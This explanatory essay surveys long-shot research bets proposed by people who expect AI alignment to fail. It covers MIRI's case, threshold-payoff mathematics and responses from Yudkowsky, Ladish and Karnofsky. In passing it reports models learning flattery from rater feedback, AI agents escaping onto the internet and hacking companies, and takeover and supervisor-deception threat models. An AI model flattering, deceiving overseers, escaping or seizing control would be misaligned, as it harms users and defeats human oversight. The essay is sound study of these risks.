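# Long-shot research bets made by people who expect mainstream AI alignment to fail

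## Who expects alignment to fail, and what they propose instead

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers, or humanity at large, intend. This is especially hard when a system is more capable than the people who oversee it. The leading AI companies are working towards such systems, and their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in every field, including science and strategy, to follow soon after.

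A small group of people think alignment will almost certainly fail on its present course, and put the chance of failure at roughly 95% or more. Some of them have concluded that the sensible thing to work on is a long shot, a project that is unlikely to succeed but would greatly raise the chance of survival if it did.

### The usual way of working

Much alignment research is incremental empirical work in which researchers test and improve methods on existing AI models. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most important technique in use, people rate a chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that people would rate highly. Researchers study the result and find, among other things, that the model flatters its users because raters like flattery. They write a test for flattery, change the instructions to the raters or the training data, train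 again and compare the results. Each round should produce a somewhat better model and a technique that may also work on the next one.

Hardly anyone claims that today's techniques will be enough. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that these techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they depend on human supervision and people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the field badly off track for the same reason, but it is optimistic that alignment is a solvable machine-learning problem, open to real experiments as models advance. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree about where better methods will come from, and whether testing and fixing weaker systems can produce them in time.

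### Why the pessimists think it will fail

Their first doubt is whether training can give an AI the goals its developers intend. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), a long technical report, starts from the work that people will want powerful AI to do, such as curing cancer. People can describe the result they want from such work, but they can't write down the steps in advance. A system able to do it has to get around obstacles that no one foresaw, so it must choose actions by their outcomes, and it will pick up new facts and skills as it goes. Training, however, acts on outward behaviour. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and nothing in the process reliably picks out the intended one.

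*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of the case, makes the same point with a comparison to evolution. The institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but it left humans with rough stand-ins for that, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. This taste helped people survive and reproduce until they invented junk food.

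The pessimists think developers cannot find the most important faults the way engineers usually do, by running the machine. MIRI argues that many of the problems do not appear at all in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", with a system that could kill everyone if they got it wrong. Good conduct by a system with no real chance of seizing control is poor evidence of how a system would behave if it had one. MIRI compares this to assessing a candidate for high office by watching them play a board game, when the candidate knows that you are watching. Human ratings also fail here, because raters cannot judge plans they do not understand.

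Many people hope to have AI systems do the alignment research themselves. *Without fundamental advances* argues that this is circular, because an AI that could give useful help would already need aligning. It defines useful help as something like a thirtyfold speed-up in building a more powerful AI that its makers can trust, and it considers such research as open-ended as curing cancer. MIRI also worries that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few people can tell a sound solution from a lethal one, and everyone with a favourite proposal has reasons to oversell it.

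The pessimists apply a low standard. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for certainty or a perfect fit with human values, and he does not think the field is on course to meet even this standard.

The 2024 report argues about what is likely under current methods and leaves open that a safe, powerful AI is possible in principle. It also acknowledges that mistakes in it could dramatically change its conclusions. The strength of its case depends almost entirely on how sharp the break is between systems that researchers can safely study and systems that they cannot, and recent events do not settle that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares and the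 writer Duncan Sabien, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. A pessimist can say that present methods failed to prevent this, while a defender of incremental work can reply that people noticed the failure, survived it and can now learn from it, and that step-by-step research has always depended on such failures.

### From alignment research to a campaign for a halt

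Soares's July 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* reviews other people's research proposals, including efforts to read the internal workings of neural networks and a scheme for getting models to report what they know. He asked how each would deal with the "sharp left turn", his name for the moment when a system's abilities suddenly carry over to new domains but its trained good behaviour does not. He thought some of the work was worth doing, but found almost nothing aimed directly at that problem. He also briefly discussed engineering exceptionally intelligent children, which he favoured trying even though he doubted there was time for it.

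Soares sees alignment as similar to mastering any other scientific field, but harder because people probably have to master it before they have spent much time with the thing they are studying. He has flatly denied that he considers it extraordinarily difficult as a technical matter, though people often read him that way. He is less hopeful because hardly anyone works on the hard parts. Yudkowsky, who had announced his own loss of hope a few months earlier in a post known as "Death With Dignity", is more pessimistic. He no longer believes that this civilisation would solve alignment even with thirty to fifty years of hard work.

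MIRI's history helps explain the pessimism. It spent years on ambitious bets of its own, rather than incremental work on existing models, before it gave up on the field's chances. It was founded to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and in 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research push. By December 2020 Soares was reporting that the push had "largely failed".

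MIRI formally changed course in a strategy update that its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published in early 2024. It now thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research could move fast enough to prevent human extinction, in large part because time seemed short. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers had given a median of nine years until AGI. But the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action look more plausible. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Its aim, stated in a companion document, was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

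"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," MIRI wrote in the update, adding that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. So even its advocates consider the campaign for a halt a long shot, though it is a political bet rather than a research one. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the choice in a footnote. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage (the work where its skills add most, relative to its other options) over the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical staff, and technical work that could support regulation.

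MIRI was no more optimistic by late 2026, when its *Research* page described alignment research as "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" and as a fairly small part of the institute's work. It now focuses on halting the development of increasingly general AI, by talking with policymakers and writing papers on how an international agreement might work. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) launched a channel for AI news and analysis and reported six new papers from its technical governance team.

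Published estimates of extinction risk measure different things. MIRI says that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Soares told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% but does not think extinction is inevitable. His lower figure need not reflect a milder view, since it has a deadline and allows for government intervention. For example, a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years and a 90% chance of extinction if they do would give 54%. Neither MIRI's figure nor Soares's is the chance that alignment research fails, which is what defines a near-certain pessimist, and MIRI describes that chance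 only in words.

### Four long shots

A halt would only buy time, and somebody would have to use it. Four technical projects come up repeatedly as candidates.

Cognitive emulation is a proposal by Conjecture, an AI company in London, to build AI from bounded components that reason in steps humans can follow. The company hopes to produce useful systems whose work people can check, instead of a single large network that nobody understands.

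Research on provable safety aims to give mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay within set limits. These guarantees rely on a formal model of the world, so they are only as reliable as that model.

Human intelligence enhancement means using genetic methods, other biological methods, or devices to raise people's cognitive ability well above the present human range. The enhanced people would then work on alignment, with a better chance of solving it than anyone has now.

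Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would. If it worked, an emulated researcher might think faster than a living one and would already have a human's values, so no training process would need to instil them.

MIRI's leaders favour human enhancement and brain emulation, which would change who builds AI, over cognitive emulation and provable safety, which would change how it is built. According to the MIRI update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. Soares also sees a practical advantage for regulators. He thinks an official would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume work on AGI, whereas enhancing or emulating humans carries far lower risks and success is much easier to recognise.

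One commenter on the update objected that mind uploading and serious cognitive enhancement seem many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI is probably only a few years off, so the only winning strategy is to slow AI down. Another commenter accepted the same timetable but argued for starting to build the field of uploading at once, because a pause might be short or fragile and the world would need trained researchers ready when the pause began.

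### Questions that come apart

The argument for betting on such projects combines several claims that can be true or false separately. One is that a project with a poor average result but a small chance of an enormous one might do more for survival than a dependable project that is sure to fall short. This claim assumes that survival depends only on whether progress in alignment passes some required level, so a near miss is worth no more than a distant one. Whether the reasoning holds, and under what conditions, is a question of probability that one can examine without knowing about brains or formal proofs.

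Whether any of these four projects could succeed depends on engineering, biology and timing. A payoff that rewards risk is no reason to back a project that cannot work or would work thirty years too late, so someone could accept the whole argument about payoffs and still find no bet worth making.

It is hard to tell from outside why someone picks a particular bet. A mathematician who decides that proofs are humanity's best hope may have compared the options carefully, or may simply want to keep doing mathematics. Thiergart's dissent shows the difficulty, because there is a respectable argument for working where one's skills count for most, but it is also a comfortable argument to accept.

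The project a person supports is also an unreliable guide to how pessimistic they are. One participant in the public debate over MIRI's update had argued since 2011 for enhancing human intelligence before attempting AGI, yet put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, with doom including the loss of most of the future's value as well as extinction. This person also thought MIRI was probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, and two of them would like to see humanity pursue cognitive enhancement, but the institute devotes most of its effort to persuading governments to stop AI development.

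## Why a payoff threshold can favour risky research

If survival depends only on whether alignment progress passes a required level (a threshold payoff), a plan with a worse average result can still offer a better chance of survival, as long as its results vary widely enough. The further its average falls short, the more its results must vary.

### The model

Call the required level of progress T. A research plan produces an uncertain amount of progress, which follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the plan's average result. The standard deviation measures its spread, and about two thirds of results fall within one s of the mean. The chance that the plan reaches T is

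P(success) = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The fraction (T − m)/s is the gap between the average result and the requirement, counted in standard deviations. Success becomes more likely as this fraction falls. A better average always lowers it, but a wider spread lowers it only if there is a gap to close.

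*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) uses the same formula for animals looking for food and shows where the effect of spread changes direction. The derivative of the fraction with respect to s is (m − T)/s². When m is below T, this is negative, so extra spread raises the chance of success. When m is above T, extra spread lowers it. When m equals T, the chance is 50% whatever the spread. If a plan's average is below the threshold, extra spread alone can never raise its chance of success above 50%.

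| Average result | Chance of success, s = 1 | Chance of success, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit above T | 84% | 69% |
| Equal to T | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit below T | 16% | 31% |
| 2 units below T | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 units below T | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 4 units below T | 0.003% | 2.3% |

If someone expects the usual kind of research to fall three units short of the threshold, doubling the spread of outcomes raises the chance of success about fiftyfold, from 0.13% to 6.7%. Riskier plans usually have worse average results, so suppose this one falls four units short on average instead of three. Its chance of success is still 2.3%, about seventeen times that of the steadier plan. The riskier plan would have to fall six units short on average before the two were equally likely to succeed.

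For someone who expects ordinary research to end up one unit above T, the same doubling cuts the chance from 84% to 69%. Two people can therefore agree on everything about a pair of projects and still back different ones, because they disagree about how much progress is needed to survive.

A wider spread raises the chance of success by a large proportion, but sometimes by only a few percentage points. Lim and colleagues compare a guaranteed meal with a variable meal of the same average size, and the difference in survival shrinks towards zero as that average moves away from the threshold in either direction. Likewise, doubling the spread adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success for a plan one unit short of the threshold, but only 2.3 points for a plan four units short. The most it can add is about 16 points, for a person who starts with roughly a 9% chance.

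Someone who puts the chance of failure at 95% gets nearly all of this benefit, as their chance of success rises from 5% to about 21%. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of success ends up just below 1%. Among people who are nearly certain of failure, the argument is therefore strongest for the least pessimistic.

### Why this is ordinary expected-value reasoning

A person can prefer the riskier plan without being reckless or enjoying risk. If survival counts as 1 and failure as 0, a plan's expected value is its probability of success, so choosing the plan with the higher probability is ordinary expected-value maximisation. The preference for a wider spread of outcomes comes entirely from the all-or-nothing payoff.

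Risky research would lose this advantage if every unit of progress saved the same number of lives, because only the averages would matter. The steady plan, which falls three units short on average, would beat the risky plan, which falls four short, however widely the risky plan's results varied. On this analysis, most disagreements about long shots that people describe as being about risk are about whether partial progress is worth anything.

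### Bold play in the casino

In a 1965 book, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out a gambling version of this problem. In their example, the mafia will kill a man unless he repays a debt in full. He has only part of the money, and he can gamble it at a casino where the odds favour the house.

Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after the book, compares two ways to play such a game at even stakes. A timid gambler bets one unit at a time until she reaches her target or goes broke. A bold gambler bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If each bet wins 48% of the time and the gambler has 50 units and needs 100, Siegrist's formulas give timid play a 1.8% chance of success. Bold play has a 48% chance because it stakes everything on a single bet. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better than bold play when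 the odds are against the player. If each bet wins 52% of the time instead, timid play succeeds about 98% of the time and bold play only 52%.

This supports long shots less than it seems to, because the reason bold play wins does not carry over well to research. The house keeps an average of 4% of every stake. The timid gambler makes about 1,200 bets before the game ends and is ruined by the repeated losses, while the bold gambler bets only once. The bold gambler also finishes with more money on average, 48 units against 1.8. A research long shot, by contrast, usually gives up some average progress for a wider spread of outcomes. Incremental alignment work also presumably makes progress with each step, so the pessimists' complaint has to be that this progress is too slow for the time available.

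The theorem also depends on the rules of the casino, so a person in a losing position still has to work out which risk to take. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* considers a casino that caps the size of bets. Bold play is still best if the cap is the target divided by a whole number, but it need not be best if the cap lies, for example, between a quarter and a third of the target. Siegrist also describes strategies that do exactly as well as bold play in an unfair game but don't always require the largest bet available. Under one of them, a gambler who has 60 units and needs 100 stakes 10 units where a bold player would stake 40.

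### Birds that must survive the night

A closer parallel comes from biology, where the formula is the same as for research. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a model that the biologist D. W. Stephens published in 1981. A small bird in winter must store a minimum amount of energy by nightfall or die before morning. It can feed at a steady source or at a variable one that gives the same amount on average. If the steady source will carry it past the minimum, the bird should take the steady source. If not, it should take the variable one, because only an unusually good run there can keep it alive.

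Yellow-eyed juncos behaved this way in an experiment. One feeding station gave four seeds on every visit, and another gave one or seven with equal probability. The birds preferred the reliable station at 19°C but the gamble at 1°C, when they needed more energy to stay alive.

Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, uses this case to separate two meanings of "risk". Economists usually use it to mean the spread of possible results, while in everyday speech it means the chance of harm. The cold junco seeks risk in the economists' sense and avoids it in the everyday sense, because the variable food gives it the lowest chance of dying. A researcher who backs a long shot for the reasons in the model does the same.

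Taken together, the experiments support the rule less strongly than the junco results do. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite an earlier count in which only 10 of 35 studies found animals switching between steady and variable food as the rule predicts. Lim and colleagues reply that an animal far from the threshold has little to gain from choosing correctly, so its indifference is no evidence against the rule. Either way, the mathematics of what would keep an animal alive does not depend on how animals behave. But the experiments do suggest that even animals under strong pressure to choose correctly often fail to.

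Houston and Rosenström also point out, more importantly for research, that the rule depends on the reserves an animal can expect to have at dusk. A common misreading is that an animal should gamble whenever its reserves are low. A hungry bird at midday with plenty of good food around it has no reason to gamble. Likewise, the poor state of alignment research today does not by itself favour long shots. A pessimist also needs to forecast how fast the field will improve and how long it has. If either forecast is wrong, the field may be on course to reach the threshold, in which case extra spread does harm.

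### Leaders who gamble to stay in office

In politics, the person making the decision often faces the threshold, while other people bear most of the harm. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses leaders who know more about a war than the public does. Citizens cannot tell whether a decision was sensible at the time, so they judge the leader by how the war turns out. This discourages reckless wars, but it also means that a losing leader may keep fighting a war that well-informed citizens would end. He would lose office if he ended it now, but might keep it if the war later turned in his favour.

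Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, get a similar result without assuming that the leader knows anything the public does not. The leaders in their model care only about whether they keep office, so they are neutral about risk to their own position. But they seek risk in the war when its likely outcome would remove them, and avoid it when they are safe. Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany at the end of 1916. Its political leaders were so desperate for a peace they could present as good enough that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

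A gamble can be rational for the person who chooses it and terrible for everyone else, so anyone who uses a threshold to justify a research project has to specify whose threshold it is. If falling short means that everybody dies, the researcher and the public want the same thing. If the researcher needs a spectacular result to keep a laboratory open, the same arithmetic favours risk, but humanity has no reason to accept it.

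### A football team that is losing badly

In 2022, soon after Yudkowsky announced his loss of hope in "Death With Dignity", one of his readers described an American football team trailing by 30 points with eight minutes to play. The defence will happily allow short passes of ten yards. These feel productive but use up the clock, and a team that relies on them might score one touchdown, or two with luck, when it needs four. A long pass may fail 95% of the time, but it can gain enough ground in the time left. Trick plays are even more extreme, and they tend to work only once because opponents learn to expect them.

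The reader observed that coaches seldom act on this logic, and suggested that their incentives explain why. A coach who calls one long pass after another and loses by 30 looks foolish. Moving steadily down the field and losing by about half as much is better for his career, because the fans have seen some progress and the players have better statistics.

These incentives have the opposite effect to those in Downs and Rocke's model, where a leader whose job depends on avoiding defeat gambles too much. A coach who earns credit for a respectable margin takes too few risks. Researchers who need regular publications and reports for funders are probably more like the coach. This gives pessimists some reason to think the field is too cautious, but it isn't evidence that any particular long shot deserves support.

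Other readers objected that hardly any game is a one-off, since a coach has to think about the rest of the season and shouldn't risk injuring players in a game that is already lost. One reader said that at 30 points down he would probably rest his best players, because even an all-out effort might win only one time in a million, but that at 20 points down he would play for the win. This reasoning is sound under the threshold model, because a wider spread of outcomes helps most when the target is still within reach.

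The original writer accepted most of this but had AI in mind as the exception, because if the world ends in about ten years, there is no later season to save anyone for. This is a good answer about extinction itself, but it doesn't cover the years before. Until someone builds a system able to kill everyone, research proceeds in many rounds. A group that spends two years on a failed gamble has less money and credibility in the third, and it may have learned less than a group whose modest experiments showed what to try next. MIRI's "first critical try" happens only once, but researchers can choose again each year what to study, so the comparison with the last eight minutes of a game fits better as the deadline approaches.

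### Why unlikely ideas are not enough

Even if a losing side needs high-variance ideas, the strangest proposals are not necessarily the best. A satire written for the same community took the idea that stranger is better to the point of recommending luck itself as a research direction. It suggested hiring lottery winners to work on alignment and proposed an algorithm that would search every possible solution for the one given the highest score by a random number generator.

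The joke works because these schemes resemble long shots. They are neglected and will almost certainly fail, but success would be worth a great deal. However, their chance of a payoff above T is negligible. Suppose there were exactly one correct solution to alignment and it took only 1,000 bits to write down, about 125 characters of text. A random generator would produce it about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Such a scheme has almost no useful spread in its results, because nearly all of them are the same failure.

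A wide spread of results doesn't help if none of them reaches T. Suppose a project falls one unit short of T half of the time and five units short the other half. Its average result is three units below T, with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the risky plan that had a 6.7% chance in the table, but its own chance of reaching T is zero.

A project could instead have a 10% chance of landing exactly on T and a 90% chance of ending three and a third units short. Its average is again three units below T, and its standard deviation is only 1. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would give a 0.13% chance of reaching T, but this project's chance is 10%, the highest possible for any project with those two figures.

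"Variance" is therefore loose shorthand for what a pessimist should want: probability above the threshold. Someone who proposes a long shot has to explain the steps that could take it past the threshold and give some reason to think each is possible. A commenter took seriously one suggestion in the satire, to pair researchers for short conversations in the hope of unexpected connections. That idea at least has a mechanism, since people who know different things may combine their knowledge.

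The bell curve can also mislead here. Nobody has measured how the results of alignment projects are distributed, and the table's figures for plans three or four units short depend heavily on the far tail of the curve, which is the least understood part. The numbers illustrate the argument but can't be used to estimate any project's actual odds.

### Partial progress and other complications

The model assumes a sharp threshold, and its case for risky research is much weaker if the threshold is blurred. Suppose that a result exactly at T gives a 50% chance of survival, a result two units short gives 16%, and a result two units beyond gives 84%. The steady plan that falls three units short on average then has a 9% chance, up from 0.13%. Doubling its spread still helps, raising the chance to 14%. But the risky plan, which has double the spread and also falls one unit further short on average,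 has only an 8% chance, slightly worse than the steady plan. Under the sharp threshold, it had seventeen times the steady plan's chance. Uncertainty about where T lies has the same effect as blurring it, because progress that looks insufficient might turn out to be enough.

A threshold is also less sharp when there is still time before the deadline. Houston and Rosenström point out that the bird's payoff is a sharp step only at dusk. Earlier in the day, the value of its reserves follows a smooth curve, because a bird that is slightly short at noon can still make up the difference and one that is far short probably can't. A bird that has to survive several nights also benefits from having reserves left in the morning. Incremental alignment research is valuable in the same way while someone still has time to build on it. A pessimist who gives it no value must believe that the deadline is very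 close, or that nothing learned from present systems will apply to the dangerous ones. Many of the pessimists' arguments defend the second belief.

There may also be more than one threshold. An animal may need one level of reserves to survive and a higher level to breed. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which survival is worth 5 and survival with breeding is worth 7. An animal that can already expect to survive does best with a moderate gamble, which gives it a chance to breed that a safe choice would not, without the risk of death that comes with a larger gamble. Hummingbirds in one experiment preferred the middle option. People who want humanity to survive and also to have a good future have at least two thresholds, so the research with the widest spread of outcomes may not be their best choice even when ordinary progress looks disappointing.

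The model also gives every result below T a value of zero, which assumes that nothing is worse than failure. Doubling the spread raises the chance of doing at least three units better than average from 0.13% to 6.7%. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, it raises the chance of doing at least three units worse by the same amount, and the calculation leaves out any harm from those worse results.

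## Which world to work for when alignment is probably hard

The threshold model treats the required level of progress as known, but a pessimist only strongly suspects that it is high. People who believe humanity is probably doomed can therefore adopt opposite policies. Some work on what would succeed if alignment turned out to be easier than it looks, since they think nothing will help otherwise. Others think alignment is almost certainly hard, so they work only on what might succeed even then.

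### A break-even between easy and hard worlds

Suppose alignment is either easy, meaning researchers can achieve it by testing and fixing one model after another, or hard, meaning they can't. In this invented example, a given amount of incremental work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. The same effort spent on a long shot adds 0.2 points if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy.

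If p is the credence that alignment is hard, incremental work adds 10 × (1 − p) points on average and the long shot adds 0.2 × p. The long shot is better only when p is above 10/10.2, or about 98%.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Points added by incremental work | Points added by the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.198 |

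With these figures, incremental work is worth more than two and a half times as much as the long shot, even to someone who is 95% sure that alignment is hard. This is because incremental work would do so much good in the 5% of cases where they are wrong.

A person can also think failure is more likely than alignment being hard, since humanity could fail at an easy problem through haste or carelessness. Someone might be 90% sure that alignment is hard, expect certain failure if it is, and give even odds of success if it isn't. They would then put the overall chance of failure at 95%, yet incremental work would be worth over five times as much to them as the long shot.

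The break-even depends only on the ratio between the two gains. With gains of 10 points for incremental work and 0.2 for the long shot, the odds that alignment is hard must be better than 50 to 1. If the long shot added a full point, the break-even would fall to 10 to 1, or a credence of about 91%. It would fall by the same amount if incremental work added only 2 points, perhaps because large companies already do most of it and one more researcher makes little difference. But if, with the original gains, incremental work also added 0.1 points in the hard world, the break-even would rise to 99%, and if it added 0.2 points there, the long shot could never do better.

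Few people's estimates of these probabilities are steady enough to settle a close decision. According to a colleague, Soares thought in 2014 that there was about a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He raised his estimate to at least 10% after a conference where important people in the field seemed cooperative and well informed, but later became more pessimistic again.

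### "Death With Dignity"

In his post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky argues against desperate bets, even though he says humanity will not solve alignment "or even try very hard". He proposes that people help humanity die with slightly more dignity, and defines dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival.

He then imagines a questioner with a clever scheme for saving the world, who asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no, partly because people who accept one convenient assumption to escape a hopeless alternative tend to accept more for the same reason, usually without keeping count. Five independent assumptions with a 20% chance each have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all being true. He writes that if it ever made sense to risk everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so exactly once.

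He also thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because he is wrong about the problem in some way that helps. In his view, this is unlikely to be an error that anyone had planned around, and the people able to use it will be those who stayed realistic and kept their resources and judgement intact. He expects most surprises to make matters worse, heavily discounts untested plans and believes that desperate schemes usually do harm.

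The advice to be ready for an unexpected opening is vague, but Yudkowsky had given an example a few months earlier. He wanted an organisation that could run large machine-learning projects in secret with trustworthy staff, because he thought people would probably need one to exploit any such opening. No such organisation seemed to exist, and he was not sure how to create one. A MIRI colleague later suggested building excellent experimental teams in advance, so that they could act quickly if someone found a promising method.

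Yudkowsky's warning is compatible with the break-even calculation. A person can give an unlikely world its proper weight in a decision and still believe that it is unlikely. The mistake is to ignore how unlikely it is and plan as though it were certain. Supporters of either policy can make this mistake. An engineer may assume that present methods will keep working because they see no alternative, and an enthusiast for brain emulation may assume for the same reason that the technology will arrive in time.

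The post's April Fool's Day date left many readers unsure how seriously to take it. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, the MIRI colleague explained that the pessimism and the advice were sincere, although the "0%" chances of survival were not literal. The only jokes were the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and a closing answer that pretended the whole post was an April Fool's joke. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with Yudkowsky. When the colleague had surveyed its researchers a year earlier, only five replied, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

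### Counting survival in bits

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, wherever it starts.

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
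| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% and raising it from 50% to 67% both add about one bit of log odds, but the second adds about 170 times as much probability. Yudkowsky chose the measure partly for morale, because it is easier to work for a whole bit than for a gain in probability that rounds to zero.

Measuring progress in log odds can lead to different decisions than measuring it in probability. Suppose someone is 98% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but gives 2% to the possibility that it is really 50%. A project that would add one bit in either case, doubling the odds, raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.43 percentage points, and more than three quarters of that gain comes from the 50% case. Someone who cares about probability should therefore look hard for projects that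 would help if the pessimists are wrong, but someone who counts bits has no reason to favor them, because a bit counts the same at any starting probability.

Averaging log odds can also count against long shots. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%. A steady project would certainly double it, while a long shot has a 1% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise changes nothing. The long shot is three times as good, because it gives about a 0.6% chance of survival and the steady project gives 0.2%. But the steady project's average gain in log odds is about 1 bit, while the long shot's is only about 0.1, a 1% chance of gaining about ten bits.

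The long shot's score also depends on when someone calculates it. Before anyone knows whether the long shot has succeeded, it has raised the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, a gain of about 2.6 bits. One of Yudkowsky's readers therefore objected that the measure was incoherent. The measure could also make people avoid learning relevant facts, because those facts might push their estimates far up or down and so lower the average.

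A defender replied that log odds are a rule for the short run. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should refuse a wager with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all, even though she would gain slightly on average. People who are far from safety should likewise make proportional improvements to their odds while they wait for a better opportunity, even though only the probability of survival counts in the end. This is a good defence if there is time for improvements to add up. Someone who expects only one more chance to act should go by probability and, in the example, choose the long shot.

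### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy but found the name demoralising, because it made him think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he proposes "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, so a good player works out which draw could still win and plans for it, however unlikely.

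Ladish does not want people to pick one clever scheme and assume it will work. He thinks someone who knows of no out should look for one, such as by searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptionally talented researchers or looking for policies that would buy time. He accepts that people may work on one necessary part of a plan even if they doubt that the other parts will work out. In his view, this differs from believing in a comfortable improbability, because any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right.

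Readers noted that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, the ways it could still win. A supposed out may be worthless, and people may be able to name only a small share of the real ones. A plan that looks sensible because "this is our only chance" may therefore destroy chances its author never noticed.

One reader added that the next few turns may go better than a losing player fears. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of drawing the winning card, but there is a 10% chance that the opponent will make a mistake that careful, ordinary play could exploit. Gambling everything on the card would then halve the player's chances. The equivalent gamble in AI would be to abandon ordinary alignment work just before alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Ladish conceded that finding outs was very hard and said he knew of none, though he was working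 on things that an out might require.

By the following year, some people were using the phrase to justify acting as if alignment were easy, because otherwise everyone was doomed. Another alignment researcher objected that Yudkowsky had warned against this retreat into falsehood. The researcher argued that people should multiply the probability that alignment is hard by what they could achieve in that case, do the same for the easy case, and compare the results. This researcher thought the hard case was likely enough, and their own plan for it workable enough, to continue.

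By the same break-even calculation, a researcher who is 80% confident that alignment is hard needs a plan that adds a quarter as much in the hard world as incremental work adds in the easy one. If incremental work is worth 10 points, the plan must be worth 2.5, more than twelve times what the illustrative long shot offers. The researcher's decision therefore depends mainly on their confidence in the plan.

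Some replies challenged the premise. One commenter believed alignment was fairly easy because of the evidence, not because the belief was comforting. Another still thought the hard problem had to be solved, but expected ideas from work on easier problems to help solve it. If so, incremental work has some value in both worlds, and the break-even point shifts further against long shots.

### The case that luck could be enough

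Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky with a prospect he called "success without dignity". Even assuming that the AI safety field would hardly grow and produce no surprising insights, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He thinks the world is on the steep part of the success curve, where many small improvements each make a real difference.

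His story begins with AI systems at roughly human level, which might be easy to align. They might learn from human writing what a supervisor wants, and modest further training might be enough to make them act on it. Deceiving the supervisor might be too difficult to be worthwhile while the systems were only about as capable as people. Developers could also train other AI systems to monitor these ones, search aggressively for failures, and use whatever they could learn about a model's internal workings.

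Aligned systems would then have to keep dangerous ones from taking over. Karnofsky thought they might do this by finding a cheap alignment method that worked for more powerful AI, demonstrating the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict monitoring, or fixing security holes fast enough to contain a hostile system. He accepted that AI might quickly pass human level before any of this happened, that human-level AI might already have ambitious goals, or that a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each of these was less than 50% likely.

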